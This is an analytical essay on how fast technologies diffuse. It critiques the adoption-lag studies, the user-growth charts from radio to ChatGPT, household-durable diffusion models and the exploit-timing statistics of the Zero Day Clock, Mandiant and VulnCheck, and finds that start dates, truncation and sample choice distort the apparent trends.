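Electric cars have a lag of 37 years because Fink and colleagues count from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype city car. Solar power has a lag of 56 years because they count from 1954, when Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the working paper, also reproduces an International Energy Agency chart that gives other possible starting dates. In that chart, solar power reached the market in 1983 and the lithium-ion car battery in 2008. If the estimated arrival dates are unchanged, using these starting dates cuts the lag to 27 years for solar power and 2 years for electric cars.

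Wind power's lag, by contrast, grows from 23 years to 44 when measured from the prototype, which the chart dates to 1957. Fink and colleagues start from a large Danish turbine of 1978, the same year the chart gives for market introduction. Electric cars can therefore be among the slowest of the recent technologies or tied with 4G as the fastest, depending on the start event.

Estimates for synthetic fibre have the same problem. Comin and Mestieri date its invention to 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues date it to 1924 and find 37. Both results put the average arrival at about 1960, so nearly all of the difference in lag comes from the invention date.

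The choice of dates also affects the trend. Fink and colleagues date all three mobile networks from their first commercial launch, after engineers had finished developing them, but date solar power and electric cars from early prototypes, and mobile phones from the first call on a portable handset. This makes the newest technologies look faster than those from the decades just before them. The bias doesn't affect the whole record, because they also date some older technologies, including railways and electricity, from the start of commercial service.

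A forecaster should use adoption lags measured from the event that matches the question. A government that has just learned of a laboratory prototype needs lags measured from prototypes. For a technology already on sale, those lags include years of development that have already passed.

### The trend after 1990

Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented after it. The 5.7% figure comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G. These three networks could have provided up to 51 lags across 17 advanced economies, but only 12 remained in the calculation. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the result for advanced economies.

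The 90 observations worldwide cover only three inventions. The average lag fell from 8 years for 2G to 7 for 3G, a decline of about 1.3% a year, which is close to the older trend. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from 4G.

The estimated lags may also depend on when the statistics begin. The logarithm in the equation is defined only for years after arrival, so the method can't place a technology's arrival later than a country's first recorded figure. For four of the six new technologies, the median lag nearly equals the time between the invention and the first year of data.

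| Technology | Invention date used | First year of data | Years between them | Median lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 | 37 |
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 1983 | 29 | 59 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 1979 | 1 | 25 |

The fall in lag from 2G to 4G may therefore mostly reflect statisticians counting each new network sooner after its launch. Solar and wind power don't have this problem, since their median lags are far longer than the wait for data. Tractors and fertiliser may have it, because both have a median arrival year of 1961 even though they were invented 18 years apart.

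The mobile figures count people living within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone, while most of the other series count machines or output. This weakens a second finding, that developing economies now use recent networks as intensively as advanced ones or more so, at 98% of the advanced level for 3G and 135% for 4G. Each person in range counts once, regardless of how much they use the network, so the measure can't show heavier use in rich countries. Even coverage hasn't converged for 5G. According to WIPO, 12% of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

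Without the mobile networks, the internet is the only evidence of faster arrival after 1978. Its average lag in the two later studies is 6 years, counted from 1983, when the modern internet's technical rules were adopted. The lag would be about 20 years if counted from 1969, when the internet's forerunner, ARPANET, carried its first messages.

### How much of the decline is real

The decline in adoption lags between the nineteenth century and the decades after 1950 is much better supported. Inventions of 1855–1892 took about 50 years to reach the average country, and most of those from 1950–1973 took about 14. Different start dates could change any one of these lags, but the difference would disappear only if they shortened most of the older lags by decades.

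Right truncation, which exaggerated the speed-up in laboratory biotechnology, is a smaller problem within each technology here. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, 99% of the lags for mobile phones were 20 years or less, although the records covered 30 years after the invention. If many slow countries were missing, more lags would fall between 20 and 30 years.

Truncation can still affect which technologies are in the sample. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes records for more than 100 technologies, but the later studies used only those with data for a broad range of rich and poor countries. As with the list of laboratory techniques, this probably leaves out slow recent inventions, so the true decline is likely to be smaller than the fall from 50 years to 14. Genetically modified crops are a slow modern example. According to WIPO, they take 16.5 years on average just to get from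 discovery to regulatory approval.

### From civilian goods to weapons

The makers of nearly all the technologies in these studies wanted to sell them. A country could adopt mobile phones by importing them, without being able to make one. Its adoption lag therefore depends much more on income, infrastructure and trade than on how hard the technology is to copy. The holder of a weapon usually refuses to sell it, so a rival has to build its own, steal the design or find a willing supplier.

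Countries adopted civilian technologies invented after 1950 with much shorter lags than earlier ones, but the spread of nuclear weapons slowed. The states that had nuclear weapons restricted access to them, and most states chose not to build them.

Weapons can also spread faster than civilian technologies, so a civilian lag is not a safe lower limit for a weapon. Britain answered Germany's use of chlorine gas with its own within five months, and the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States. Civilian inventions of 1903–1924 typically took 39 years to reach the average country. A government that is at war or fears a rival will pay more than any ordinary buyer would. It may also need to match only one other state, so the average lag across all countries is a poor guide to how fast it will catch up.

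The record is more useful once a restriction ends. If the holder of a dual-use technology puts it on general sale, other countries can buy it like any other product, and existing infrastructure may let it spread very quickly. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, compared with about four decades for the telegraph and the car. But the telegraph figure counts from invention, while the ChatGPT figure counts from public release, after its developer had built it and decided to offer it worldwide. The comparison shows how quickly people can start using an online service, but not how long another country would need to build one.

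## Consumer products from radio to ChatGPT

Popular charts rank technologies by how long each took to reach 50 or 100 million users. Older charts list 38 years for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet, all for 50 million users. Newer ones usually list about two months for ChatGPT to reach 100 million. Taken at face value, these figures mean ChatGPT gained twice as many users as radio in less than 1/200 of the time.

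### Where the numbers come from

In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, Hannemyr (2003) traced the three older figures to a graph in a May 1997 report on internet retailing by the bank Morgan Stanley. In the graph, radio starts in 1922, television in 1950 and the internet in about 1994. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce restated the graph in a sentence, giving 38 years for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. The department counted the internet's four years from 1993, when the graphical web browser Mosaic appeared, to 1997, when rough estimates put worldwide use near 50 million.

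The Morgan Stanley graph shows about 50 million radio users and 45 million television users in the United States in 1960, or 28% and 25% of the population. Hannemyr's reconstruction, based mainly on census data, gives 149 million and 142 million. Hannemyr could not explain the difference, and the bank's analysts did not reply to questions about it. The bank probably counted homes instead of people. The average American household had about 3.3 people in 1960, so Hannemyr's totals correspond to 45 million homes with a radio and 43 million with a television, close to the bank's figures. If the bank did count homes, the famous comparison is between American homes with a radio and individual internet users worldwide.

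People changed what the figures meant as they repeated them. A financial newsletter used the same three numbers for Asia, and a book called *Planet Internet* used similar ones for the whole world. In 2004 an article in a leading computing journal cited Hannemyr's paper as proof that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. The paper had found the opposite, as Hannemyr complained.

### The same comparison as a share of the population

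Hannemyr counted each medium's years of spread from when the American public could first get it in roughly its lasting form. For radio this was the first commercial station in 1920, for television the end of wartime restrictions in 1945, and for the internet the first commercial providers in 1989. Counting from these dates, all three passed 50 million American users in less than ten years. The table divides Hannemyr's user counts by the US population at the time.

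| Medium | Users after 5 years | Share of population | Users after 10 years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio (from 1920) | 17 million | 15% | 56 million | 46% |
| Television (from 1945) | 16 million | 11% | 80 million | 48% |
| Internet (from 1989) | 6 million | 2% | 79 million | 28% |

The internet took ten years to reach 28% of Americans. Radio and television took a little over seven, assuming they grew steadily between the dates in the table. The real difference is probably larger, because Hannemyr counts everyone in a connected household as a user, and a family was more likely to share a radio than an internet connection. The internet would seem to have spread faster if the denominator included only people with a computer at home, but that would leave out the years it took people to buy computers.

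Pack makes a similar correction for the whole world in *Have you been fooled by the social media hype?* He takes 50 million radio listeners to be 38% of Americans at the time, and the same share of a world population of 6.8 billion would be about 2.6 billion people. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were about 2% of the roughly five billion people then online. They arrived very quickly, but the chart compares them with radio listeners who made up a much larger share of a much smaller population.

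### Free services and new wires

The telephone spread slowly by any of these measures, taking about 43 years from the first switchboard, in 1878, to reach 50 million Americans. A telephone company had to run a wire to each customer and build exchanges to connect them, and early telephones worked only over about 20 miles. Longer lines could also fail commercially. In 1885 a regional company announced it was closing its 200-mile section of the line between Boston and New York, which worked well but did not earn enough.

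ChatGPT's first users already had a computer or phone, an internet connection and a browser, and they could try the service for free. Other companies had spent decades building that equipment and persuading people to buy it, and ChatGPT's two months don't include that time. The internet had a smaller advantage of the same kind. CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy had about 8 million subscribers between them in 1994, and they connected their services to the internet in 1994 and 1995. CompuServe had been signing up customers since 1979, but they appear in the internet's record as a sudden gain.

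Being counted as a user also implies less actual use when the product is free. A family that bought a television in 1950 spent a lot on it and probably watched it most days, but someone who typed one question into ChatGPT and never came back could still count as a user that month.

When choosing a reference class for a dual-use technology, a forecaster should ask what a new user would have to build or buy. A program that runs on ordinary computers resembles a web service in this respect, and a uranium enrichment plant is closer to a telephone network.

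### Thirty-one household durables

*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) tested the belief that products spread faster than they used to, using data on 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. It fitted a logistic curve to each product and measured how long the product took to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated ceiling. The ceiling is a share of households, so population growth does not distort the comparison as it does in the charts.

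The climb took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Its length in years is about 4.4 divided by the slope of the curve, so the slope doubled over those 34 years, from 0.32 to 0.64 a year, a rise of roughly 2% annually.

Van den Bulte then looked for the causes. Purchasing power had risen, unemployment had fluctuated, and the population and the mix of products on sale had changed. Products with several competing standards early on, such as personal computers and video recorders, appear only late in the data, and they spread faster than others after reaching 5% of homes. After accounting for all these factors, Van den Bulte found no remaining trend over time.

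A product launched in 1980 did spread through American homes faster than one launched in 1946, but the later date did not cause the difference. A forecaster who shortens an estimate because a technology is new assumes that whatever made earlier products spread faster also applies to this one.

Forecasts can differ widely depending on whether adoption is assumed to have kept accelerating. For a household product that reached 5% of homes in 2025, the climb would take about 4.2 years if the slope kept rising by 0.09 a decade, the average in Van den Bulte's data. It would take about 2.8 years if the speed kept growing by 2% a year, and 6.9 years if the causes of the acceleration stopped operating in 1980. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how incomes, population and products have changed since then, which the old curves can't show.

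Some of the causes apply to dual-use technologies more than others do. Rising incomes could help an amateur biologist buy equipment, much as they helped families buy televisions. They do little for a weapons project that has plenty of money but is badly managed, as Iraq's was.

However, statistics can't fully separate these causes, because there are only 31 products and purchasing power rose alongside many other things over most of the period. Some of the effect attributed to income may come from something else that grew at the same time, such as advertising. Van den Bulte's result is good evidence that ordinary economic and social changes can account for the whole trend, but weaker evidence about how much each contributed.

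The need for infrastructure can delay the start of a product's spread without slowing it later. Radio, television and mobile phones needed expensive stations or masts, yet they spread faster than other products once they were in 5% of homes. Much of the construction was probably done by then, and each new station made a set more useful to everyone within range. Van den Bulte's measure leaves out the early delay, so it is a poor guide to how long a technology will stay with its first few users.

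### From launch to takeoff

Other researchers who have studied that early stage call its end takeoff, the point at which low sales start to grow rapidly. In *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field, Muller and Peres cite Golder and Tellis's study of 31 American product categories. Categories introduced after the Second World War took six years on average to take off, and only 1.7% of the potential market had bought them by then.

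Muller and Peres also describe a puzzle. Studies comparing different products, such as Van den Bulte's, found that newer ones spread faster, but studies comparing successive generations of one product, such as black-and-white and colour television, usually found or assumed that each generation spread at the same rate.

These generational studies mostly use the Bass model, a relative of the logistic curve. In it, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in a given period is:

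p + q × (share who have already adopted)

Here p stands for outside influences, such as advertising, and q for the influence of earlier adopters. If p is zero, the result is a logistic curve with slope q.

Stremersch, Muller and Peres tried to solve the puzzle with data on 39 technology generations in 12 markets, including televisions, game consoles, disk drives and steelmaking. They found that the average time from launch to takeoff fell from 17 years for generations introduced before 1940 to 3.7 years for those from 1940 to 1980 and 1.6 years for later ones. The year of launch accounted for this drop, and once the analysis included it, being a second or third generation made no statistically significant difference. After takeoff, p and q did not change significantly from one generation to the next in any market except steelmaking.

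So the wait before takeoff became shorter, while growth after takeoff looked much the same. The similar growth fits Van den Bulte's finding that the changing mix of products explains part of the acceleration, because generations of the same product are more alike than a refrigerator and a video recorder. It fits less well with the finding about purchasing power, since richer households should also have bought later generations faster. The generational estimates may be too imprecise to detect a change of 2% a year, especially because some generations were only a few years apart.

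For many dual-use technologies, the wait before takeoff is the more relevant stage because governments care most about the first few new holders. But all 39 generations seem to have taken off eventually, so the data omit products that flopped and may also omit slow recent ones. The products included were also meant for sale, like the civilian technologies in the cross-country studies, so the fall from 17 years to 1.6 is a poor guide to technologies that their holders keep secret.

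### The dispute over Bayus's finding

In 1992 the marketing scientist Barry Bayus estimated diffusion curves for a large set of home appliances and found no relationship between how fast they spread and the year they were introduced. Van den Bulte and other critics objected that results of this kind rested on biased estimates and invalid inference.

The bias is easiest to see in products that are still spreading. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, fitted the Bass model to real and simulated data and found that the estimated ceiling tends to be close to the number of adopters so far. Under realistic conditions, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the imitation coefficient, q, by 30%. For a logistic curve, overestimating the slope by 30% would make a ten-year climb look like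 7.7 years.

Recent products usually have the shortest records, so this error would tend to make adoption appear to accelerate when it hadn't. It can't easily explain why Bayus found no acceleration, although random error in the individual curves could have hidden a moderate trend. Van den Bulte's later study estimated the ceilings and speeds of all 31 products together, so it should depend less on any one short record. It is the stronger evidence of the two, and most later studies also found acceleration.

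Bayus had better support for a narrower claim about personal computers. INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) summarises his study of about 600 manufacturers and 2,800 models between 1974 and 1992. Models seemed to be spending less time on the market, but established firms were not shortening the lives of their products. Newer firms had entered with machines based on older technology, and those machines were withdrawn sooner. Sales of 8-bit computers peaked after 11 years, and sales of their 16-bit successors peaked after 14.

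This study measures the lifetime of a model rather than how fast people adopt it, so it neither confirms nor refutes Van den Bulte's findings. In both studies, however, a change in the mix of cases could produce a trend that disappeared among similar cases. The average time to build a nuclear bomb may have risen for the same reason, as states with weaker institutions made up more of those still trying.

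### Generative AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, avoided the main faults of the popular charts by asking a representative sample of Americans whether they used AI. In late 2024, 45% of adults aged 18 to 64 did. A year later, their update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, put the figure at 54.6%. Adoption therefore rose by about 22 percentage points a year in the first two years after ChatGPT's launch and by about 10 in the third. This record is too short to estimate a ceiling on adoption.

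According to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), national surveys show people adopting generative AI for work about as rapidly as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s. This makes the contrast with the past much less dramatic than the charts suggest. It is a little surprising that AI did not spread faster, since personal computers were expensive, while ChatGPT had a free version that people could use on the computers already on their desks.

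The comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, ChatGPT in November 2022 and the IBM PC in 1981. Both technologies were on sale earlier. OpenAI began offering businesses access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, in 2020, and Bayus's records of desktop computers begin in 1974. Counting from those dates would add about two years to AI's time and seven to the computer's, so AI would appear to have spread considerably faster than the computer. The mass-market launch is a reasonable starting point for studying how consumers respond to a finished product, but not for forecasting how fast a laboratory prototype will spread.

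The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that people can try a tool without relying on it. The 2024 survey supports them. Late that year, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. A headline figure of 45% and a figure of 10% can both correctly describe adoption, but the 10% figure is closer to what most people mean by depending on a technology.

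Use at work has grown since then. In January 2026, 43% of American workers said they used AI on the job, according to St. Louis Fed economists quoted by TechInformed. That number may not be directly comparable with the earlier 27%, which covered a single week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tasks. In 80% of occupations and 40% of job tasks, at least one worker in five used generative AI, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half did. Some people used it for many more of their tasks than others who did similar work, and measures of how suitable a job is for AI explained only about half of the variation between workers.

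The leading chatbots were available in both Europe and the United States, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large differences in adoption between the two and within Europe. Workers' age and education and the kinds of firm they worked for can explain part of these gaps. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged AI use.

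*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., 2026) reports that the United States is ahead of Europe in AI adoption in surveys of workers but behind in surveys of firms. An employee may use a chatbot without the employer's knowledge, and a firm may report using AI when only one department does. Someone forecasting how soon criminals will adopt a new tool must also choose whether to count groups or individuals, and usually has no survey of either.

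## Exploits for software flaws

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Exploits are very easy to copy, so one would expect them to spread faster than bombs or laboratory techniques. A widely quoted figure seems to confirm this. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack supposedly fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024.

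That figure covers disclosed flaws, so the delay shows how long attackers take to turn public knowledge into harm. Other exploits begin as secrets because an intelligence agency or a criminal group found the flaw first and told nobody. They spread when someone else finds the same flaw or steals the code, which has often taken years. Most published statistics are about disclosed flaws, but a secret exploit is more like a new weapon that its holder wants to keep.

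### The Zero Day Clock

Most disclosed flaws get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes each entry with a date. Other catalogues list known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one, and the security company VulnCheck keeps a larger one.

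Sergej Epp, head of security at the software company Sysdig, combined these sources on a website called the Zero Day Clock, using 3,515 pairs of a CVE entry and an exploit. The median gap within a pair was 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024. The site projected a median of one minute for 2028. The newsletter Resilient Cyber helped popularise the results.

The Clock subtracts the date on which the government database published a flaw from the date of the first sign of exploitation. If attackers struck first, the lag is negative. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives these results as of May 2026:

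| Year in the CVE identifier | Exploited flaws | Median lag, days | Share with a lag of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 68% |

By then the median for 2024 had risen from 4 hours to half a day. Neither figure is reliable to the hour, because about four-fifths of the exploitation dates come from catalogues that record only the day.

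The flaws in the table are about 1.5% of all those published since 2018. The Clock leaves out the other 98.5%, for which nobody has confirmed an attack. Tom's Hardware missed this when it reported that very few flaws now stay unexploited for more than a couple of weeks, and none for more than six. That is true only of flaws that attackers did exploit.

### Brian Martin's objections

Brian Martin works on VulnDB, a commercial database of software flaws, and blogs as Jericho. In *Zero Day Clock*, a post named after the site, he argued that the site's chart "shows more of a data skew than anything else". He has a commercial interest, since he thinks the site should have used paid data such as his employer's, but some of his objections can be checked against other sources.

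He objects first that the site defines its measure inconsistently. One page ended the interval at confirmed exploitation and another at the moment an exploit became available. A third page, Zero Day Clock's description of the project, ends it at the first working exploit, counts code posted on the software-sharing site GitHub, and sets negative lags to zero. The method behind the table excludes GitHub code, but according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, 19% of the table's dates come from a database of public exploit code, used where older flaws lack attack dates. The table therefore mixes two end events, attacks and published exploits, in proportions that change over time.

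The start dates are also unreliable, because CVE does not record when a flaw first became public. Martin's extreme example is a Sendmail flaw that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. A much shorter delay can make a flaw look like a zero-day, meaning one attacked before it was publicly known or patched. If a researcher describes a flaw on a blog on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March, and the government database publishes it on 20 March, the Clock records a lag of −10 days, although the attackers needed nine days.

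Martin found that the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. Google's counts also raise doubts about the trend. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 106 zero-days for 2021 and 97 for 2023, and a SecurityWeek headline gives 90 for 2025. The Clock's percentages work out to about 151, 212 and 261 for the same years. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since the Clock counts any flaw attacked on the day it is published, and Google may also miss attacks on obscure software. But the Clock's count rose by more than 70% from 2021 to 2025, while Google's fell by 15%.

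Martin's most damaging objection is that the catalogues began after the early years they describe. CISA started its list in November 2021 (Martin dates this almost a year later), and VulnCheck did not exist before 2021. Where the Clock uses the date of CISA's listing, a flaw published in 2018 can't have a lag of less than about 2.8 years, however quickly attackers used it. Only 7% of the dates come from CISA, so this can't explain the whole pattern. But if flaws were published around mid-year on average, the median lags for 2018, 2019 and 2020 correspond to attacks in August 2020, October 2020 and February 2021. Attackers may have become much more active in those months, but it is at least as likely that researchers began keeping better records then.

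An older count suggests that the Clock is missing many quick attacks. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) analysed 473 exploited flaws from 2019, compared with the Clock's 295. Attackers must have used all 473 within about two years, because the report came out in 2020. Cyentia may have accepted weaker evidence of exploitation. Still, adding 178 or more flaws with fairly short lags would probably lower the 2019 median to well below 485 days.

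The most recent years have the opposite error, truncation, which Epp's site acknowledges. When the site's figures were checked in May 2026, a flaw published that January could have a lag of four months at most. The early lags are therefore too long and the latest ones too short, and both errors make the fall look steeper than it was. They are less likely to explain the drop from 68 days for 2022 to 5 for 2023, because CISA's catalogue was already running and even the flaws of 2023 had been public for more than two years, which left time for slow attacks to be recorded. Changes in what the catalogues cover could still account for some of that drop.

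### Public code and real attacks

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) measured how soon exploit code became public. It covered 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or 4.2%. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, but a minority took far longer, which raised the mean to 91 days.

Exploit code was therefore already appearing within days during a period when the Clock's medians were a year or two. The two results are compatible because publishing code and attacking someone are different events. In the terms used for other technologies, public code gives everyone possession, while an attack is harmful use.

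According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, analysed flaws disclosed in 2023 and found that 72% of those with public exploit code had no known attack. Mandiant also looked at 41 attacked flaws that had public exploits, and in a quarter of these cases the attacks came before the exploit was public, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

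The interval also varies with difficulty. Attackers used a flaw in an online payment plugin the day after an exploit appeared, but took almost three months to use a flaw in Fortinet's network equipment. Both flaws had nearly the highest possible severity score. The plugin flaw was simple to exploit, while the Fortinet flaw took skill to get past several layers of protection, even with published code.

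Even the date of the first attack can mislead a defender, because that attack may have hit a single organisation on another continent. Cyentia found that most exploited flaws are never exploited widely. The first attack anywhere still matters to a hospital deciding how quickly to install updates, since the hospital may be the next target, but it is a poor end event for a forecast of total damage.

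### How a mean can turn negative

In the other famous series, published by Mandiant, the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The count starts when the patch, the update that fixes the flaw, is released, so a negative mean implies that attacks came before the patch on average. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, takes the figure to mean that exploitation before a patch has become routine, in a blog post titled *M-Trends 2026*.

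The mean combines two groups with different histories. Google's summary, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), defines zero-days as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available, and n-days as flaws they first exploited afterwards. A zero-day therefore has a negative lag and an n-day a positive one. In an invented example, n-days average +20 days and zero-days average −30. If z is the share of zero-days, then:

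mean lag = (1 − z) × 20 + z × (−30) = 20 − 50z

The mean is +5 days with 30% zero-days, 0 with 40%, and −5 with 50%, although no attacker has become faster at exploiting either sort of flaw. Even if attackers had slowed down, with the n-day average rising to +25 over the same period, the mean would still have fallen from +5 to −2.5.

Trimming the data does not prevent this. The security company StackHawk noted that the Clock's mean for 2026 had reached −23 hours, even though the Clock discards the highest and lowest 5% of lags. It argued that such a mean can turn negative only if most flaws are now exploited before they are disclosed. But if 70% of flaws had a lag of +10 days and 30% had a lag of −90 days, the mean after trimming would be about −18 days.

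A negative lag also depends on how quickly the software's maker releases a patch. If attackers strike on Monday and the company releases a patch on Friday, the lag is −4 days. If the company takes a month, the lag is about −30 days, which lowers the average and makes attackers look faster. Better investigation has the same effect when it traces the first attack to an earlier date.

### Mandiant's changing rules

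The share of zero-days in Mandiant's data rose from 61% or 62% in earlier periods to 70% in 2023. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* suggests that better detection may explain part of the increase, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

Mandiant's rules for calculating the mean also seem to have changed. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports that Mandiant analyzed 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022 and found a mean of 32 days, down from 44. Seven of the flaws had no patch, so Mandiant ended their intervals at the end of the year. Without this rule, the mean would have been 20 days, so the treatment of seven flaws raised it by 12 days, as much as the reported fall.

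For 2023, Mandiant reported a mean time to exploit of 5 days after removing 15 of the 138 flaws as outliers. With all 138 included, the mean was 47 days. If Mandiant did not remove outliers from the 2021–22 data, the comparable mean rose from 32 days to 47 rather than falling to 5.

To raise the mean from 5 to 47 days, the 15 outliers must have averaged about 390 days, yet CPO Magazine reports that only two n-days went more than six months before their first attack. Even if those two had each waited almost two years, the other 13 outliers would need to average nearly a year. Some of them must therefore have been zero-days with long positive lags, unless one of the reported numbers is wrong. In 2021–22, however, removing the cap on unpatched flaws lowered the mean, which implies that attacks before a patch counted as negative, as they do in the latest figures. So in 2023 Mandiant probably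 counted some zero-days differently or measured them from another event, such as disclosure. Because the figures from 63 to −7 are not a consistent series, the size of the fall does not reliably show how much attackers have accelerated.

A better test is to count only n-days, because their time to exploitation is measured from a patch that attackers have to respond to. Of the 93 n-days in the 2021–22 data, attackers exploited 29 (31%) within a month. In 2023 they exploited 56% of 41 n-days within a month. Some of this increase could be because slow attacks had less time to appear in the 2023 data. Counting only n-days that attackers exploited within six months removes most of that bias, and the shares become 29 of 70 (41%) and 23 of 39 (59%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. This is moderate evidence that attackers got faster at exploiting patched flaws, but by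 much less than the headline means suggest.

Data from the preceding period show no such sign. Mandiant's researchers noted that attackers had exploited 41% of n-days within weeks in 2020 and early 2021, compared with 44% within two months in 2021–22, and concluded that the time attackers took to exploit n-days might have grown slightly.

### Early 2026 and flaws found by AI

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. Garrity publicly supports the Clock, but his figures are less dramatic than the Clock's. The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation by the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%, and the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

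The Clock's median for 2026 is zero, although VulnCheck's catalogue supplies 74% of its exploitation dates. The difference comes mainly from how each source groups the flaws. If attackers first exploit a 2019 flaw in 2026, Garrity counts a seven-year lag under 2026, while the Clock counts it under 2019. Garrity's method therefore includes slow cases that can't yet appear in the Clock's figures for recent years. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the report, about 30% of the 495 flaws were more than a year old, and 11% were more than four years old.

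Grouping flaws by date of exploitation has its own bias when the number of flaws is growing. Published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which gave attackers many more new flaws to choose from. The average exploited flaw would have been younger even if the risk at each age had stayed the same. The median would also fall if VulnCheck's researchers happened to add fewer old cases. The drop from 120 days to 80 is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

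A fixed window avoids much of this trouble, as it did for laboratory techniques. Garrity groups flaws by the half-year in which they were published and counts those that attackers exploited within 31 days. He counts about 200 for the first half of 2026, which he considers in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Far more flaws were published in 2026, so the share exploited within 31 days fell. The 2026 count could still rise if more attacks from that period come to light.

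The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell as well. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity's growth rates imply about 1.8% for the second half of 2025. The ratio fell over the last half-year because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones. The number of exploited flaws still rose by 10%, so the lower ratio does not mean that software became safer.

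Another security company, Rapid7, reports the opposite trend for severe flaws. According to its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 7 (under 0.1%) in 2022 to 146 (0.8%) in 2025. But Rapid7 (2023) reported that attackers used 56% of a sample of about 50 flaws from 2022 within a week of disclosure. That is about 28 flaws, already more than the 7 in the later report. Better records or a change of definition probably explain part of the rise.

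The table below puts the main medians side by side.

| Source | Flaws covered | End event | Median, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 3,164 with public exploits, over six years | Exploit code becomes public | 2 |
| Zero Day Clock, 2018 | 273 exploited flaws | First recorded sign of exploitation | 771 |
| Rapid7, 2022 | About 50 notable flaws and attacks | Exploitation | 1 |
| Zero Day Clock, 2022 | 450 exploited flaws | First recorded sign of exploitation | 68 |
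| Rapid7, 2025 | Flaws that CISA listed as exploited | CISA lists the flaw | 5 |
| Garrity, early 2026 | 495 flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue | First evidence of exploitation | 80 |
| Zero Day Clock, 2026 | 44 exploited flaws | First recorded sign of exploitation | 0 |

The drop from 771 days for 2018 to 1 day for 2022 does not measure a change in attackers, and neither does the rise to 80 days for 2026. Rapid7's median for 2025 depends partly on how quickly CISA, a government agency, updates its list. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024, but that may be because CISA worked faster.

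Garrity also checked whether attackers favour flaws that AI tools discovered. He combined a list kept by researchers at Berkeley with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic, 1,061 flaws in total. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the overall ratio of 1.4%.

The two percentages are not quite comparable because the overall ratio includes attacks on old flaws, while most of the flaws found by AI are probably recent. About 70% of the newly exploited flaws were less than a year old, which suggests a rate of roughly 1.0% for all recent flaws. At that rate, attackers would have exploited 10 or 11 of the 1,061 flaws found by AI instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is no good evidence yet that flaws found by AI are either more or less attractive to attackers.

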